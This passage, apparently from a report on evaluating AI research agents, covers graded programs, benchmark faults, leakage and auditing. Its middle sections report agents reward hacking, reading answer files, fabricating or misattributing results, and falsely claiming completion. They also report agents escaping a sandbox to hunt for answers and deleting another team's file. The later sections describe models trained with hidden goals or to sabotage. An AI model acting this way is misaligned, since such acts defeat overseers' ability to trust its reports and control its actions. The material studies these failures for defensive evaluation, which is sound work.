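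## What is being graded when the answer is a program?

Many benchmarks require the agent to submit a program. NewtonBench requires a Python function that expresses a law of physics, so the program itself is the finding. Other benchmarks require code that loads and analyses a dataset, where the program is the method and the finding is the number or file it produces. Both kinds of program are convenient to grade because a computer can run them, but a program can give the right output without containing a law or a sound analysis.

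### A function that isn't a law

In the world with altered gravity, one line of Python is enough to state the law. But a function can also contain special cases, hundreds of fitted constants, a numerical solver or a table of measurements.

Suppose an agent never works out the exponent. It notices that doubling either mass doubles the force, then sets both masses to 1 and measures the force at 100 evenly spaced distances from 1 to 10. It submits this:

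```
import numpy as np

distances = [1.00, 1.09, 1.18, ...]    # 100 measured distances
forces = [1.000, 0.878, 0.778, ...]    # the force at each one

def discovered_law(m1, m2, dist):
    return m1 * m2 * np.interp(dist, distances, forces)
```

The `np.interp` function draws a straight line between neighbouring measurements. The next table compares this submission with the true law and with a formula that has an exponent of 1.6 instead of 1.5. Both masses and the constant G′ are 1.

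| Distance | True force | Interpolated table | Exponent of 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.523 |
| 5.5 | 0.0775 | 0.0775 | 0.0654 |
| 20 | 0.0112 | 0.0316 | 0.0083 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0316 | 0.0006 |

At distances between 1 and 10, the interpolated table is never wrong by more than 0.4%. NewtonBench tests its gravity laws in exactly this range, so the table would easily beat the formula on predictive error, and only the separate comparison of formulas would reject it. Outside the range, the table repeats its first or last value. At a distance of 100, it gives a force 32 times too large, while the formula's is 37% too small.

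Tables get much harder to build when there are several inputs. If the agent hadn't understood how the force depends on the masses either, it would have needed to tabulate all three inputs. With 180 measurements, it could have covered six distances, six values of one mass and five of the other. The distances would be 1.8 apart, and at a distance of 1.9 the interpolated force would be 59% too high.

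An agent that submits a table hasn't found the law, but submitting one isn't necessarily dishonest, and the table may be useful. Engineers have long used tables for the properties of steam.

### Limiting what the function can hold

A polynomial with ten constants can pass through any ten measurements taken at different inputs, so benchmark makers often limit the number of constants. In DiscoverPhysics, the agent can leave at most five constants for the grader to fit.

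Sample submissions that Wiemann and colleagues published show that this limit helps but doesn't guarantee much. In the world with invisible particles, GPT-5.5 used all five constants on a formula that included a nonexistent central trap, and its predictions were still very poor. In another world, Qwen3.5-397B used only one constant and submitted an inverse-square force, although the true force weakens more slowly with distance. Its predictions passed with a mean squared error of only 0.0005, probably because the two laws nearly agree over the distances that the test particles covered. The submission still failed that world because the judge gave its explanation 0.5 out of 1.

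The limit also applies only to constants that the agent leaves for the grader to fit. One agent wrote an exponent of 1.5 directly into its code and left only the strength of the force open. An agent could write a table into the code in the same way, though it would still have to explain the world's laws in words.

Refitting can make a submission worse. In a gravity world, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted the correct law with a constant of 1/(2π), or 0.159, which the judge accepted as accurate. The grader refitted the constant to four of the agent's 14 noisy paths and got 0.191, about 20% higher, but the submission still passed.

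SciLaws-Bench sets a separate limit for each problem on how many constants a formula can have. In the problem about the charge inside a proton, for example, the limit is eight. But counting constants isn't enough, because a program can hide a whole table in one long number and recover it by splitting the number into groups of digits.

Huang and colleagues therefore add a check to every problem in SciLaws-Real. An LLM judge searches the submitted code for large arrays, lookup tables, averages copied from the data, separate values for each group, and other ways of moving constants outside the declared formula. Ordinary fitted constants are allowed. Failure rates ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash to 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, or about 11 of 118 problems. GPT-6 failed on one problem.

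These rates are hard to interpret because the judge may make mistakes. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 92% of 892 rubric checks overall, but failures of this check are so rare that the judge could miss many of them with little effect on that figure. The penalty applies only to the validity score, so a hidden table can still raise a model's average fit.

Testing the function on new situations is a defence that doesn't depend on reading the code. One SciLaws-Real problem is about how crystals bend light of different colours. The agent gets data on 11 materials, and the test uses three others, so a table of the first 11 is useless. The grader lets the agent's program fit a few constants to part of the data for each new material, but it has to limit these constants because the program could otherwise use them to build a new table.

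### When the law needs a solver

A DiscoverPhysics law usually describes how particles accelerate, but the benchmark scores their positions. The submitted function therefore also needs a solver, which calculates the acceleration from the current positions, advances the particles by a small time step, and repeats until it reaches the requested time. The law may take two lines of code and the solver twenty, and a mistake in either can ruin the score.

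Formatting mistakes also affect the score. In one world, Qwen3-235B's program returned positions for only the five particles the model controlled, while the grader expected all 35. The mismatch crashed the comparison, so the program got an infinite error. Its law was also wrong, but a correct law in the same format would have got the same error.

The grader stops refitting constants after 180 seconds. In two worlds with 26 particles, it ran out of time without finding a usable fit and kept the values the agents had suggested. Opus 4.7 had suggested nearly correct values and passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, although its law also lacked a force that pushes every particle in the same direction. A time limit makes the score depend partly on the speed of the grader's computer.

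### When the program does an analysis

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws 102 tasks from 44 published papers in fields such as bioinformatics and geography. Every answer is a Python program, which the benchmark runs. The program must finish without an error and save a file with the right name, and the file's contents must pass a test written for that task. The table shows four of these tests.

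| Task | What the result must achieve |
| --- | --- |
| Predict whether drugs are toxic and approved | A score of at least 0.77 on held-out drugs |
| Find existing antiviral drugs that might treat COVID | The same top five as the reference program |
| Work out when someone fell asleep and woke up from a motion sensor | Times close to the reference program's |
| Map the gaps in Toronto's fire-station coverage | At least 60 points from GPT-4o, which compares the map with the reference |

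Running without an error is a weak sign of success. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best set-up produced a program that ran and saved its file in 86% of tasks, but passed the test in only 34%. In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) built 565 tasks of the same kind and found a similar gap when they tried 75 of them on a newer model, GPT-5.4. Its programs ran 83% of the time and passed 39% of the time.

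Resemblance to the reference program is an even weaker sign that a program solves the task. Chen and colleagues also scored how closely each program's text resembled the reference, and gave every successful program full marks. Among the unsuccessful programs, the best system, which solved 42% of the tasks, averaged about 80 out of 100 for resemblance, and a system that solved 4% averaged 79.

With a rubric, graders can give credit for the parts of an analysis that went well. Two people who didn't know which programs had passed marked five stages of each of the 102 programs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet: loading the data, processing them, modelling or plotting, formatting the output and saving it. Nearly all the successful programs got full marks for loading the data, while a quarter of the failed ones got less than half. Scores for formatting and saving hardly differed between the two groups.

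But the rubrics came from the reference programs, so a program that works can lose marks for using a different method. In some tasks, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicts as well as the neural network in the reference program. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a rater might overlook this and mark the random forest down.

### Right answers from wrong programs

A test of a program's output doesn't check how the program produced it. In the study of soaked seeds, the test accepts 2.3 to 2.7 days, and a program that keeps the mouldy batch reports 3.1 and fails. If the program also mishandles the seeds that never sprouted, and this lowers the result by 0.5, it reports 2.6 and passes, even though either mistake alone would make it fail.

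Correct programs can fail too. The sleep task compares times using Python's `isclose` function, which by default allows a difference of one part in a billion. For seven hours of sleep, that is about 0.00003 seconds. Unless the test sets a looser limit, a program that defines falling asleep in a different but reasonable way will fail.

Sometimes the test contradicts the instructions. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to compare each task's instructions, reference program, test and software environment. They found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that its makers confirmed, although nine experts had helped check the tasks before release. One task asked for a list of drugs as SMILES strings, which are text codes for molecules, but the test searched for drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Another task named the wrong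 data file, and in a third the reference program confused a correlation with R².

Moussa and colleagues corrected the benchmark and retested several small models. The largest gain was 1.7 percentage points, and one model's score fell slightly. The faults should affect strong agents' scores more, as faults in CORE-Bench did.

Most faults seem to come from choices that the instructions don't mention. In 50 questions from BixBench, experts found 24 problems, 21 of which involved missing or ambiguous instructions. In one question, the reference program adjusted for sex, but the question didn't ask for this. The experts missed at least one similar case, in which the reference program silently dropped two samples, but all five models detected it.

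Together, the models found 20 of the 24 known problems for less than $15. They also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 272 warnings that matched no known problem, Tu and colleagues considered only 24 strong, and these concerned five questions. Sorting the warnings took less than an hour, so the method looks worthwhile as a first check.

### Can a language model write the tests?

PhD students needed 175 hours to write and check tests for 50 tasks, so Moussa and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the tests for D3-Gym. They then ran Claude's tests and the human-written ones on 424 programs for those 50 tasks, and the two agreed 87.5% of the time.

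This is much less impressive than it sounds, because most of the programs were wrong. Tests from a simpler method rejected every correct program and still agreed with the human tests 86.1% of the time. The published percentages imply the following counts for Claude's tests:

| | Passed Claude's test | Failed Claude's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the human test | 39 | 20 |
| Failed the human test | 33 | 332 |

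Claude's tests therefore rejected a third of the correct programs, and nearly half of the programs they accepted were wrong. Cohen's kappa is about 0.52. GPT-5.4's pass rate of 39% depends on tests of this kind and could be too high or too low.

Moussa and colleagues also used such tests to select training examples, and the models they trained scored higher on ScienceAgentBench, which has human-written tests. Tests good enough for training may still be too unreliable to measure how well an agent does.

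### Why the same program can give different results

A program's result also depends on the software it uses. ScienceAgentBench starts with seven common Python packages, scans each program to see what else it needs, and installs it. If a program doesn't specify a package's version, it may run with a different version from the one it was written for. For example, the default random forest in the popular package scikit-learn had 10 trees before version 0.22 and has had 100 since, so the same line of code can train a different model.

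Many programs also use random numbers, for example to set a neural network's starting values. Suppose a sound method for the toxicity task scores 0.78 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. It will fall below the pass mark of 0.77 about 16% of the time. A slightly worse method that averages 0.76, with the same standard deviation, will pass about 16% of the time. Chen and colleagues report the best of three attempts, which would give the worse method a 41% chance of passing at least once. Fixing the random seed makes a program's result repeatable, but that result could still be lucky.

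Hardware can change a program's output even when nothing is random. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split a long sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The differences are usually tiny, but they can grow over a long simulation or change which of two nearly equal drugs ranks fifth.

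Benchmark makers can supply a fixed software environment, run programs several times and widen the tolerance. They can also leave out difficult cases. Chen and colleagues dropped one task because its reference program didn't reliably reproduce the result, and four others because they took too long or were too hard to set up. As with CORE-Bench, the remaining tasks are easier to reproduce than much real research.

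Outside benchmarks, people often lack the information needed to repeat a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of the work it covered came with code but only 38% with random seeds and records of the runs.

### Does the code do what the report says?

A report adds what code usually lacks, such as the reasons for a choice, the meaning of a quantity and the limits of a conclusion. It can also mention analyses that the agent tried and abandoned, which the final program rarely contains. But a sentence such as "we adjusted for temperature" could describe several procedures, and the code may not contain any of them.

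In the seed study, suppose the agent writes in its report that it excluded the mouldy batch. Its code is meant to remove seeds labelled "moldy", but the data use the spelling "mouldy", so it removes nothing. The program prints 3.1 days, and the agent reports that number. Anyone who reruns the code will reproduce the result, even though the report describes a different analysis. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) makes the same general point about bioinformatics: reproducing a result doesn't show that the paper describes the code correctly.

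*Dude* (2026), a system that compares papers with their code, checks claims in both directions. Here is how it would classify three differences in the seed study:

| What the report says | What the code does | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mouldy batch was excluded | Removes nothing | Conflict |
| The effect was the same in every tray | Never analyses the trays separately | Omission from the code |
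| Nothing about slow seeds | Drops seeds that took over 30 days | Omission from the paper |

*SciCoQA* (2026) uses a narrower definition. It would count only the first difference, because it ignores missing details, missing code and different values for adjustable settings, such as how fast a neural network learns. Mismatch rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) checked 75 papers that five AI research systems wrote about computing problems, such as scheduling database transactions. They reran each submitted program where possible and compared its score with the one in the paper. Only 42% of the worst system's papers passed this check. An LLM judge also compared each paper's description of its method with the code. The share of papers with a matching description ranged from 20% to 80% across the four existing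 systems.

Small mismatches are probably more common than these figures suggest, because a description failed only if it presented a fundamentally different algorithm. The fifth system checks each claim against its evidence while it writes. Its descriptions matched in 14 of 15 papers, compared with 12 for the best of the others. A difference of two papers could be due to chance, and Meng and colleagues designed both the system and the audit.

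### What can running the code settle?

Running a program shows whether it works in a particular environment and whether it produces the reported number. Running it on well-chosen inputs can show more. For example, a grader can check whether the seed program excludes the mouldy batch by deleting that batch from the data and running the program again. If the program already excludes the batch, the result won't change. Here the result would fall from 3.1 days to 2.5, which would reveal the mistake even if nobody had noticed the spelling.

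The judge in SciLaws-Real tests formulas in a similar way. It varies one input while holding the others at typical values, mostly within the range of the observed data. The interpolated table of gravity would therefore pass a check that force falls with distance, but it would fail if checked at distances beyond 10, where the table is flat.

Other questions need a grader who understands the subject, such as whether a mismatch between the report and the code changes the conclusion, or whether an unusual method is a mistake or an improvement. Deleting the mouldy batch shows whether the program used those seeds, but the grader still has to judge whether it should have. If soaking caused the mould, excluding the batch would hide one of soaking's effects.

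## How can an agent score without doing the research?

A score is evidence of research ability only if the agent earned it by doing the research. An agent can instead find the answer online, read files left in its workspace, exploit how the benchmark calculates the score, or report work it never did. The first two are forms of leakage, in which the answer, or information that gives it away, reaches the agent during the test. Reward hacking is a broader term for raising the score in any way other than doing the task as intended.

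Agents do this without being told to. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 38 tasks with ordinary instructions. They found reward hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, but only 2.9% of runs on tasks that required a specific piece of code.

### Answers within reach

The British funding agency ARIA came across leakage while testing Albert, its own AI scientist. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds (chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect), each with about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth. Albert is a harness in which a language model proposes hypotheses as theorist, picks one to test as director, and runs the experiment on simulated instruments as technician. Each run can last 24 hours, and language models then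 count the rules Albert found.

In ARIA's early runs, agents could see old logs and shared folders, and they sometimes tried to inspect earlier attempts instead of finding the rules through new experiments. This could distort the score badly, because ARIA runs each model three times in each world and keeps the best run. If later runs can read the logs of earlier ones, three separate 24-hour attempts become one 72-hour attempt. ARIA now isolates the runs and restricts the agents' memory. It doesn't report how often agents tried to read the logs or whether doing so helped them.

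GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. But ARIA doesn't deduct points for wrong rules, so a theory padded with guesses could also score well, and isolation doesn't fix this.

Shared records can spread cheating as well as answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked with a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen a cheat.

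Cybersecurity tests show most clearly how much leakage can inflate a score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 tasks. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In the other passes, they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading answer files in the test's infrastructure. These tasks have short, exact answers that an agent can copy, so cheating is probably less common on research tasks that require a long report. But many research benchmarks also ask for a short answer, and in CORE-Bench an agent could sometimes read it from an old output file.

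### Shortcuts in the data

An agent can also inflate its score without seeing the answer or touching the grader. For example, it might have to use the size and moisture of seeds to predict when they will sprout. Each packet of seeds also has some unmeasured peculiarity that affects the timing. If the training data show that seeds from packet 17 sprout two days later than expected, the agent can add two days to its prediction for every other seed from that packet. This raises its score on a test with the same packets but doesn't help with a new packet.

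*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts like this in machine-learning tasks. The agents had to improve their predictions on a public test set, and the researchers then checked the final program on a hidden set without the shortcut. In one kind of task, sources appeared in both the training data and the public test set, as the seed packets did. In another, the test set contained near-copies of training cases. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably beat 50%.

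Across seven agents, the judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% on tasks with shared sources, 72.5% on those with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. In the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents named the shortcut, questioned their own method or otherwise showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time.

The models in this test, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the latest. Current models differ widely in how often they cheat, at least on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios, listed 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model, so a model's developer isn't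 enough to predict its rate.

Gray Swan's definition is broad enough to cover both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious failure, but a different one from inflating a research score.

### Reports of work that never happened

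When the answer is a report, an agent may be able to raise its score by describing better work than it did. Into the Unknown has agents write follow-up papers, and a judge checks each paper against the code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this integrity check. The table shows the problems Lee and colleagues found in them, and many papers had several.

| Problem | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
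| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Baseline results are misreported | 15 |
| The code contains fixed results presented as calculated | 2 |

Only three agents wrote any papers that passed: GPT-6 Astra (11 of 15), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). A similar problem appeared in MLR-Bench (2025), an older benchmark for machine-learning research. Lee and colleagues cite its finding that about 80% of the coding agents' tasks contained fabricated or invalid results.

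The 114 papers were not all frauds. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) read the judge's explanations and found cases such as a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and one that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Because one failed item fails the whole check, a slip like this counts as much as an invented experiment.

The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also strict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same rubric. Opus passed 12 of them and Astra had passed 6, so most of the sample failed under either judge.

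Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced individual numbers to the agents' files. Of the 211 reported results they labelled, 53 had no proper support. Six of these were missing from the files. The other 47 were in the files, but the agents reported them as something else, such as presenting the baseline's result as the new method's, or a single run's result as an average. The researchers conclude that misattributing real numbers is a major problem.

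Their own control makes it less certain that the unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than invented. When they shifted reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the new values also appeared somewhere in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore usually have had a match too, and would have counted as misattributed. Almost the same share of the unsupported numbers had a match (47 of 53). Those with a closely related match, such as a baseline's result, probably were misattributed. But in a few cases the only match was an unrelated line from a timer, and the agent may well have made those numbers up.

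Selective reporting is harder to spot because every number is real. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained nearly identical models many times, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only briefly or not at all. Picking the best run can produce a respectable gain through luck alone. If results vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 identical runs will typically beat the average by about 1.9 points.

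Agents also say they have finished when they haven't. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 97 scientific workflows. In one, the agent uses 18 microscope images to measure how quickly cells close a gap, then submits its code, two tables, two plots and a report. A run passes only if it meets every requirement, and the best agents passed 20.6% of the tasks.

In Claude Code, 641 of the 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message claiming completion, as did 90.1% of the successful runs. These figures imply that only about 15% of the runs that claimed completion had passed, compared with 12% of all runs, so the claim is almost worthless as evidence of success. A false claim needn't be dishonest, since many of the agents that made one had met most of the requirements and may not have noticed what was missing.

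### What each defence can miss

The most basic defence is to keep the grader where the agent can't read or change it. *FrontierChallenge*, for example, separates the reference results and scoring files from the materials the agent sees. But an agent can still learn from the score itself. The smallest version of BaitBench's coin-flip task has 20 public test cases, and a random set of predictions has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right, a score of 70%. An agent that tries 50 random sets and keeps the best has a 95% chance of reaching that score without access to the grader's code.

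Restricting network access stops an agent from looking up the answer, but not from recalling it from training. It also removes the literature and software manuals that researchers normally use. Lee and colleagues left internet access on because the original authors knew of no published version of the follow-up work that an agent could copy. Restrictions can also fail. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident appears in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors").

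Graders can also rerun the submitted program in a clean environment that contains only the original data. If the result depended on a leftover file, the program will crash or give a different result. But rerunning doesn't catch a number that the agent typed into the code or a score inflated by packet numbers, because both come out the same every time. Rerunning long analyses like those in BixBench3 also takes a lot of computing time.

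Fresh hidden data would expose the trick with the packets. In BaitBench's two prediction tasks with numerical answers, the typical program that the judges classified as reward hacking had an error about 1.0 higher on the hidden data than on the public test. For the other programs, the difference was about 0.01. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so this doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. Hidden data expose a shortcut only if they differ from the public data in a way that makes it fail, so the makers need to anticipate it. If the hidden data had come from the same sources as the public data, the shortcut would have worked there too. For an open-ended paper, there may be no hidden data to test against.

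Graders can check the claims in an agent's paper against its logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks up each reported number in the agent's result files and compares the words around it with the labels on the matching entry. When the program confirmed a number, human annotators agreed 92% of the time (78 of 85). But it confirmed only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were also supported, so a failed check is only weak evidence that a number is unsupported. The program also skips whole numbers, so it would miss the paper that claimed ten repetitions when there were nine.

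A language model given the same evidence found nearly all the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Both methods rely on files the agent wrote, and a number can match its log even if the experiment was badly designed.

These checks can also favour agents that produce tidy files. The program confirmed 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, not to how easy the files are to read, but they also estimate that the program finds only about a third of the supported numbers. It couldn't have confirmed 76% of Astra's numbers unless Astra's files were unusually easy to match.

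The remaining defence is to read the transcript of everything the agent did. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a language model read entire transcripts and label any cheating. It calls the resulting rates lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards institute, has people confirm each case its tool finds, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover cases the tool missed. Judges can also disagree. On BaitBench's coin-flip task, one judge found reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other found it in 21.0%.

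*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts but not for any others the agent finds.

Asking the agent is much less reliable. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in a set of UK AISI tests took banned shortcuts and, when asked afterwards, called this wrong less than half the time.

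### Resourcefulness or cheating?

The two institutes judge cheating by different standards. UK AISI says a model cheats if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. NIST's category of solution contamination covers information beyond what the test's makers intended and what would be available in the setting that the test imitates.

Albert's attempts to read old logs show why this matters. If nobody had told the agents to stay away from the logs, it would be hard to say they broke a rule, and ARIA accepts that using them was "not irrational". In a real laboratory, a new researcher who didn't read the old notebooks would waste time. But by NIST's standard, the logs contaminate the result. The simulated worlds are meant to stand in for unsolved problems, whose solutions aren't in any notebook.

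ARIA allows some sharing between runs in a second test, in which agents mix 40 compounds to make the best material. In some versions, an agent can pass general advice about good strategies to later runs, but software blocks specific settings and answers. Whether memory counts as leakage therefore depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

Likewise, a farmer who will keep sowing seeds from the same packets should use the packet numbers, because they improve the predictions. Half of BaitBench's runs had no rule about this and told the agent to improve the public score, so calling the shortcut cheating there seems harsh. In the other half, the instructions warned against this kind of leakage, so the rate of 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning, is much better evidence of misconduct.

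Clear rules against cheating help but don't solve the problem. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The agents also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, so forbidding one way of cheating may push them to another.

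Benchmark makers can reject a score without deciding whether the agent behaved badly. If an agent innocently opens a file containing the answer, its score no longer shows whether it could have found the answer itself.

### How should benchmarks report affected runs?

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes 42, but cheats in 16 of those passes, roughly the average in Kouremetis's tests. Counting the 16 as failures gives a score of 26%. Leaving them out gives 26 out of 84, or 31%. The second method can inflate the score of an agent that cheats mainly on the hardest tasks, because it excludes those tasks from the total.

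Counting the 16 tasks as failures seems the better default, but 26% may be too low as an estimate of ability, because the agent might have solved some of them honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. The true figure could be between 26% and 42%, and rerunning those tasks without the shortcut would narrow the range. Until then, the makers should publish both the raw score and the score without cheating, since readers need both to interpret the result.

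A reported cheating rate also needs an explanation of how the makers looked for cheating. Kouremetis notes that NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST was reviewing old data collected for other purposes, and it warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. A low rate may mean that the agents seldom took the shortcuts available, that the test offered few, or that the tool missed some of the cheating. To tell these apart, readers need the rules the agent received, the access it had, and an estimate of how many known cases the detection method misses. Publishing the transcripts would let others check, but if the benchmark's answers are private, the makers would first have to remove anything that reveals them.

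## Can planted answers test agents that study AI models?

Agents now do some of the research on AI models. This work is hard to grade because nobody has an answer key for what a neural network has learned. If an agent reports that a model secretly favours one country, graders have no list of the model's real behaviours to check the report against. Researchers therefore plant a function or behaviour they know, as the makers of simulated worlds do, and ask an agent to find it.

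### Describing a function from the outside

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark of this kind, built from more than 2,000 small functions that resemble parts of neural networks. Some work on numbers and others on strings of letters. A third kind imitates a neuron that responds to one concept, such as road transport, and returns a value near 1 for "car" and near 0 for "cat". The agent can't see a function's code. It chooses inputs, observes the outputs and describes the function in words. For the number and string functions, it also submits a Python version.

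The benchmark scores the code by running it. A numeric function passes if its normalised error is below 0.1 for inputs between −128 and 128, and a string function must give exactly the right output on test strings. To score a description, a second language model reads it and picks which of three input-output pairs it fits. One pair comes from the true function and two come from other functions, so random guessing is right a third of the time.

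For string functions, GPT-4's code succeeded 23% of the time and its descriptions 82%. Guessing explains only a little of the gap, because a judge that guessed whenever it didn't know the answer would still have to know it 73% of the time to score 82%. The main reason is that a rough description is often enough for the judge to pick the right output. Suppose a function reverses a word and replaces "a" with "b", so that "apple" becomes "elppb". The description "reverses the word" is enough to pick "elppb" over "APPLE" and "bpple", but code that only reverses the word returns "elppa" and fails.

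The test of numeric code can be lenient too. In one published run, the function's value falls from 9.7 to 0.7 as the input passes 5.7. GPT-4 measured a value of 8.05 at an input of 5, yet it submitted code in which the value has already fallen by an input of 0. The code is wrong only in a narrow part of the tested range, so it would pass, with a normalised error of roughly 0.04.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but its difficulty in choosing useful tests also appeared in the simulated worlds. It identified a neuron's concept 56% of the time when it had to think of its own test words, and 89% of the time when it started with ten words, two of them related to the concept. On its own, it tended to try everyday words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a neuron that responds only to arachnids.

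### Finding a behaviour trained into a model

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* applied the idea to auditing whole language models, which means searching them for unwanted behaviour. One agent had to uncover a goal that researchers had trained a model to keep secret. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that read its internal activity. A single agent succeeded only 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used this test while developing the agent, so both rates may be too high.

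A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review the transcripts.

Testing audits on one secret goal reveals little about audits in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models to audit in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, two trained on example conversations and two on invented documents that describe the behaviour. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, half with a weaker method and half with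 a stronger one.

The auditing agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeds if an LLM judge decides that any guess is right. The table shows the average success rate, over 16 runs per model, with some of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried.

| What the agent has besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
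| The model continues raw text outside the chat format, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The agent fixes the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards honesty | 22.3% |

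The helper model accounts for the gains in the three best rows. Without it, the same tools made no difference, and the agent never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The last tool did harm because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed those false leads.

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession, and no tool added more than 2.1 points on those models. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of models in the benchmark.

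The agent was also not penalised for nine wrong guesses, whereas in a real audit someone would have to investigate them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did test for false alarms in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by mixing three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two harmless ones. A researcher who worked from an auditing agent's results classified all five correctly within two hours. Classifying them by coin toss would succeed about 3% of the time. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when summarising about 2,100 conversations.

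Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, which made the test easier. But the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the saboteurs were unusually hard to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have caught all three on its own if it had compared them with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A score in place of an open question

Agents can also try to improve models instead of auditing them. Here researchers need a measurable substitute for a question that nobody can answer yet. One such question is how people could train an AI system whose work is too advanced for them to check. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a small language model play the part of the people. It labels the training examples for a stronger model, and some of its labels are wrong. The researchers know the correct labels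 and hide them, so they can measure how well the stronger model overcomes its teacher's mistakes:

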